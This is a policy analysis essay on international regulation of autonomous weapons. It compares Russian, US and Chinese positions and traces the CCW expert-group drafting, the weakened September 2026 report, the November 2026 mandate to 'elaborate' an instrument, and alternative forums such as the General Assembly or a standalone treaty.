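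The Chinese scheme leaves a large gap between its "acceptable" and "unacceptable" categories. A drone that searches for tanks after losing its radio link fits neither category if it attacks only tanks and does not learn in flight. It fails the standard for acceptable weapons because nobody can suspend it, but it does not meet the definition of an unacceptable one. Many of the weapons that armies most want for battlefields with radio jamming fall into this gap, and the working paper does not settle whether they would be legal. If China applied its standard for acceptable weapons to everything outside the banned category, its policy would be stricter than the American one, which does not generally require that a human be able to stop a weapon at any moment.

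In its September 2026 statement to the CCW preparatory committee, China welcomed the GGE's report, supported developing rules within the convention, and hoped that states would agree by consensus on a mandate for further work. It didn't repeat or withdraw its definition. China has no publicly known equivalent of the US Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell whether its army applies the distinction to its own weapons.

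A 2017 British doctrine paper used a similarly demanding definition, reserving "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could then do. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI instead opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. This avoids relying on a definition that no weapon meets, but leaves Britain to decide what involvement is appropriate, much as the American directive leaves that decision to the Pentagon.

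### The three policies compared

| | Russia | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permits** | Any autonomous weapon that existing law allows | Autonomous weapons, most of them only after senior review | Highly autonomous weapons that humans control and can suspend |
| **Requires** | Compliance with existing law; human control in a form the state chooses; an official who answers for the mission | Appropriate human judgment, realistic testing and legal review; two senior approvals unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Compliance with existing law and a way to suspend the weapon at any time; a ban on weapons with all five characteristics |
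| **Leaves open** | Which controls are enough, and whether the definition covers loitering munitions | What level of judgment is appropriate, what error rate is tolerable, and what the revised directive will change | How to treat weapons between the two categories, and what rules bind China's own army |

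## The United Nations talks on an international agreement

Russia, the United States and China can keep these policies unless they accept an international rule. Governments have done most of their work on such a rule under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where any of the three can block it. In November 2026, after twelve years of talks, the parties agreed to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be a treaty.

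### How the convention makes rules

The convention's protocols set its limits on particular weapons. The Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation* lists five protocols, including one on explosive remnants of war, such as unexploded shells. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two of them. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it, and binds only states that accept it.

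The parties decide by consensus instead of voting, so in practice one delegation's objection can stop a protocol, a mandate for further talks or even the agenda of a meeting. A reluctant government does not need this much power to avoid being bound, because it could let the others adopt a protocol and not join. It may still prefer to block a protocol on autonomous weapons, because critics could cite it against countries that stay out, and its members might stop selling them parts.

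The advantage of consensus is that the governments with the most weapons stay in the talks. They are more likely to follow rules they helped to write, as with the protocol on blinding lasers, which all three of these powers eventually joined.

### From the first meeting to the mandate of 2023

The parties hold a review conference roughly every five years. At the fifth, in December 2016, they replaced the informal meetings they had held since May 2014 with the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016).

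Many governments hoped that the next review conference, in December 2021, would order negotiations on a treaty. Russia and the United States were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to two more weeks of discussion, which the group held on 7–11 March and 25–29 July 2022 (United Nations, 2022). At the March session, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda, so the group could talk only informally.

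The May 2023 session was not much better. Moyes (2023), in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, wrote that on the last day the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence. The session's main conclusion, which hardly anyone had disputed, was that these weapons must not be used if they cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL).

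In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the main task, which was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Elements" meant the possible contents of an agreement, and the last phrase left open whether it would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. This let governments work on the same text whether they wanted a treaty or opposed one. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will objected that, after ten years of discussion, only a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement would be a meaningful advance.

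The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He put proposals from all sides into the rolling text and kept revising it.

### Three versions of the text

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the main stages of the last year's drafting, including a rolling text of 18 December 2025, a draft report of 7 July 2026, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). The table compares the rolling text, the July draft and the final report. Its July column is based mainly on the ICRC's account of the draft, and its September column on descriptions of the final report by the chair, delegates, Human Rights Watch and the press.

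| | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Adopted report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited uses** | Weapons that cannot comply with IHL; weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires; attacks on civilians | Kept | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with IHL |
| **Manufacture and transfer** | Forbidden for weapons that cannot comply with IHL, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | Kept | Deleted |
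| **Human role** | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control, with four groups of measures | "Control and human judgment" |
| **Types of target** | Limits on types, and use only against military objects | Restriction to military objects deleted | No reported return of that restriction |
| **Area and time** | Limits on area, duration and number of attacks | Kept | Not among the reported deletions |
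| **Predictability** | Users must be able to anticipate effects adequately | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability required | All four deleted; people must be able to understand the weapon's use and effects |
| **Ethics** | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Kept | Deleted |
| **Accountability** | People and states remain responsible; states must investigate incidents | Kept | Measures kept, one of them shortened |

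Successive versions strengthened the text in some ways and weakened it in others. The December version did not require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. That requirement was added later, and Russia and the United States struck it out in September. The restriction to military objects was removed before the final session began. The ICRC wrote in August that this removal, together with the lack of any ban on targeting people, significantly undermined the text. It asked the group to restore the restriction and add the ban, but still considered the draft good enough to start negotiations.

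### The chair's cuts of 3 September

On the Thursday of the final week, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft and explained his changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed the whole paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations would not accept "shall", as it is treaty language, and changing it to "should" might have made existing duties look optional. He suggested that states return to the paragraph in later negotiations.

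Austria and Brazil regretted the loss but were ready to work with the new draft. Armenia said it would have liked the draft to mention the risk of others acquiring these weapons. Switzerland called the draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned against weakening it further, while Canada and South Korea were ready to accept it as it stood.

France and Portugal reminded the others that they were not writing a treaty, and Portugal concluded that everyone could be flexible. But both sides expected the wording to reappear in any future treaty, so a government that feared a treaty had good reason to fight over the wording at this stage.

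### The last day in September

American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The Indian news agency was summarising a Washington Post report based on documents and accounts from three people familiar with the talks. The UN had switched off its cameras, and organisers had asked campaigners to leave.

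That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past midnight without changing its official date. This is probably why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

Neither Russia nor the United States could delete a line from the report alone, but each could block consensus, which left the other governments to choose between a weaker report and none. The two countries had most of the bargaining power because they would have lost little if three years of work had ended with nothing, whereas the governments that wanted a treaty needed a text to take to the review conference in November.

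Removing the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable probably had more practical effect than any other cut. In den Bosch had acknowledged the day before that some delegations did not consider these to be agreed terms in international humanitarian law. Russia had already objected to three of the four as subjective. The American objection is more surprising, because the Pentagon's own directive requires a demonstration that a weapon is reliable under realistic conditions. The United States may accept the standard but not want other governments to judge whether its weapons meet it.

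The adopted report replaces these terms with a requirement that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. An army could meet this requirement and still deploy a weapon knowing that its classifier makes far more mistakes in some places than in others. The older ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit seems to have survived and would still restrain that army, but an investigator would have less to judge the weapon against.

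Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also omits the earlier references to design and development. Under the December text, states were to take the rules into account from the design stage onward. Designers write the target profiles and choose the training images, so they can prevent many mistakes that a commander could not notice. Existing law still requires most states to review new weapons, but the deletion makes it easier to argue that the GGE's rules apply only to the soldier in the field.

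The loss of the ethics clause matters less in law, since "due regard" would have been hard to enforce. But the clause was the only part of the December text that made room for an objection such as Heyns's, that a machine should not choose whom to kill, however accurate it becomes. The remaining provisions all deal with complying with the laws of war.

Human Rights Watch says that the report now refers only to international humanitarian law instead of international law in general. But a week later the chair described the human role as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly broader because some human rights law also applies in war. Under either description, the report no longer covers police use.

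IANS also reports that a requirement for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack was removed. The December text had no requirement that strict. Its closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, which a commander could have done before launch without seeing any of the targets. If the Post meant this clause, removing it weakened the text less than the report suggests, though a later draft may have contained a stronger one.

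### How much the governments really agreed

The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly describes the control. Greece's delegate preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia has proposed that an "upper-level control system" could switch off a weapon in place of a human operator, so that clarification is worth keeping.

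The characterization of a LAWS gained a provision on weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". Before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that this means a group the attackers have determined themselves, not a whole class of targets. This is very close to the Pentagon's distinction. The chair also said that the negotiating group had rejected proposals to define these weapons by their purpose or primary function, which would have let a government exempt a weapon by describing it differently.

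Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. Its delegate said that the word "must" in the text only restated duties that each state already had, and that the references to control and judgement set no new standard. He added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement. Other governments that accepted the same text wanted the work to become that basis.

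In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result" when he presented it to the committee preparing the review conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was "quite below our expectations" and complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. He also said that what remained was no small achievement, and that the parties should now use it to negotiate a protocol.

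Human Rights Watch similarly judged the report significantly watered down but a sufficient foundation for negotiations. This seems right, because the adopted text is a reasonable start, though poor as a set of rules. It contains a usable definition and the principle that humans must exercise control, and Russia, China and the United States all let it pass. The UN group recommended that the review conference endorse the text and decide by consensus what to do next.

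### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly that year. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties. Those 70 were a majority (55%) of the CCW's 128 parties, but the CCW does not hold votes.

Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced a count of 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The increase from 76 depends partly on how support is defined. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding agreement, and a government can be open to a treaty without strongly wanting one. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the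 leaders of the effort.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter on arms diplomacy, gives the fullest account of the following days. Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but he describes the successive proposals in enough detail to show how the majority retreated.

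| When | What the proposal would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments", with the choices still in brackets |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Work on a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
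| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the first version, and a dozen states had wanted the work finished in a single year. By Thursday the delegates were also arguing about what a protocol would contain. Under one heavily qualified sentence, it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". Even a binding protocol on those terms might have left out the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants, because the ICRC presents that ban as an addition to existing law.

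Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Delegates suspected this was a tactic. In the early hours of Saturday, Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were dropped.

Like Russia, the United States opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to a Swiss news report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. The final bargaining took place behind closed doors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the United States would have accepted the word "negotiate" if Russia had.

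The GGE will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that the group is then due to recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. One state could block the text, the recommendation or the final adoption.

### Whether "elaborate" is a defeat

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the result. Its foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" and, according to Jurist, pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The new task goes further than the old one, because the group spent three years on the elements of an instrument and must now write the instrument itself within two years.

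Critics replied that the instrument might be nothing new. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark, speaking for the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. Løvold concluded that governments serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to work outside the conference.

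The verb in a negotiating mandate matters less than the kind of document the mandate calls for. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the finished treaty in 2024. The mandate on autonomous weapons calls only for an instrument, and Russia's refusal of "prohibitions and restrictions" suggests that it does not want the instrument to contain any.

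The CCW's history gives some support to both sides. In 2002 the parties told a group of experts to negotiate "an instrument" on explosive remnants of war, without calling it a protocol, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. But at the 2006 review conference, according to a United Nations record, Austria's delegate noted with concern that five years of intensive work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had produced no protocol. A later attempt to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, failed in 2011.

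One success in three attempts is a small sample, and the successful agreement dealt with clearing up after wars, which burdens armies less than limits on a weapon they are building in large numbers. Russia also told the preparatory committee in September that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions". A binding protocol by the end of 2028 therefore looks unlikely unless Russian or American policy changes. A non-binding text seems more plausible, and the Swiss could fairly count a good one as progress.

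### Votes in the General Assembly

SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, had warned that governments would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing talks. They extended the talks, but other forums remain open. The largest is the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states can take part and none has a veto.

Austria brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons there in 2023. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on this and the next two annual resolutions as follows:

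| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against |

Russia voted against all three. The full Assembly later adopted each of them by a wide margin.

The resolutions passed by large majorities, but a government could support any of them without committing itself to a ban. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, the second arranged two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, and the third encouraged the CCW parties to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations. The count of 98 in November 2026 is a better measure of support for binding rules than the 156 votes, even with its loose wording.

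The American reversal is clearer in two other votes. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that in November 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on military AI in general by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but this time it voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It explained that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. It also opposed a resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which passed 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

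After the first resolution, the Secretary-General issued a report in 2024. According to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, another article in Løvold's newsletter, he encouraged the Assembly to take up the issue in parallel with existing talks, because the Assembly is the most inclusive body and can consider more than IHL. Talks there would return to the questions about policing and human rights that the GGE's report leaves out. He also wanted a treaty by 2026, a deadline that governments are about to miss.

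The General Assembly can also adopt treaties. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the international arms trade at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty has been in force since 2014, and China, which abstained, joined in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could do the same if the GGE produces a strong text and one or two states block it, so they have good reason to keep working on the CCW text even if they expect a veto.

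### A treaty outside the United Nations talks

Willing states can also negotiate by themselves, as they did over anti-personnel mines in 1997. Cluster munitions are a closer precedent, because there too a CCW review conference had just disappointed supporters of a ban. After the 2006 conference failed to agree on negotiations, Norway invited interested governments to Oslo, where talks began in February 2007. The governments adopted a treaty in Dublin on 30 May 2008 (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, *Final Document*, 2008).

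The treaty banning cluster munitions was negotiated in fifteen months, partly because the governments that most wanted to keep the weapon stayed away. More than 110 states have joined, but the United States, Russia and China never have. The treaty didn't stop Russia and Ukraine from using cluster munitions in their war, or the United States from supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

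Autonomous weapons would be harder to deal with in this way. Campaigners could photograph unexploded bomblets in a farmer's field, but a photograph of a drone would not show which mode it was operating in. Treaty members would have to rely on trust or agree on how to check one another's compliance, which the GGE has hardly discussed.

### Voluntary declarations

In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 countries endorsed. It asks them, among other things, to test military systems that use AI or autonomy and to train the people who use them. Governments that dislike treaties often prefer declarations because they are not legally binding and do not need parliamentary approval.

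A separate series of summits on military AI began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the text of the second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed the list, but the United States and China did not.

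A declaration can still help allies that want to work to the same standards, and armies sometimes write voluntary principles into their manuals. But the summit in Spain suggests that weakening a text will not necessarily attract the great powers. Under its present government, the United States seems to object to international rules on AI in general, so it may not support even a text without legal force.

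### A strong treaty without the powers, or a weak text with them

The usual argument for staying in the CCW is that a treaty without Russia, the United States and China would not bind the armies that matter most. As a rough test of this argument, suppose that states willing to join a strong treaty cause a share *s* of all harm from autonomous weapons, that the treaty would prevent a fraction *r* of that harm, and that a weak universal text would prevent a fraction *w* of all harm. The strong treaty does more good if *sr* is greater than *w*.

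If the willing states caused 10% of the harm and the treaty prevented half of that, it would prevent 5% of the total. A weak text would do better only if it prevented more than 5% of the harm everywhere. A text that only restates existing duties, which is how Türkiye reads the September report, might prevent almost nothing, but one that persuaded the main powers to keep strict limits on area and time could prevent much more than 5%.

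Probably neither the September report nor the treaty the ICRC proposes would have saved the three people a Russian drone killed at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The report requires control and human judgement, but Russia holds that each state may choose the form of control, and could say that it exercised control by sending the drone to that address. The ICRC's treaty would clearly forbid the attack, because a propane tank at a filling station is not a military object by nature, but Russia would not have signed it.

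The better argument for a strong treaty is therefore its effect on other countries. Most countries don't make these weapons yet and will decide over the next few years whether to buy them. A treaty would bind its members before they bought any, and would shrink the market for exporters such as Türkiye. The argument is weakest for countries next to Russia, as the land-mine treaty showed.

A weak text could also do harm. If governments adopt a document that requires only "control and human judgment", an army whose officers approve targets in a few seconds can cite the document as proof that it meets the international standard. Negotiators who later wanted stricter rules would have to argue against a text that their own governments had accepted. However, some of the GGE's work would be useful in any forum. A treaty conference could use its definition, which Russia and the United States have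 already accepted at least as a working description.

Nothing in the GGE's new mandate stops governments from preparing a treaty elsewhere while it meets, so they do not have to choose between the two yet. The history of cluster munitions suggests that discussion in other forums can be productive, although Russia has called it counterproductive. In June 2007, four months after the Oslo talks began, the United States dropped its opposition to negotiating on those weapons in the CCW. A rival process may be the best way to make the GGE's work serious.

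Two sets of talks would be harder for smaller countries to staff than for larger ones. According to IANS, the American and Russian delegations in September each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries sent. A foreign ministry with two or three people working on disarmament can't follow both sets of talks closely. The states willing to start separate talks would probably have to pay some of the other countries' costs or wait until 2028 to begin.
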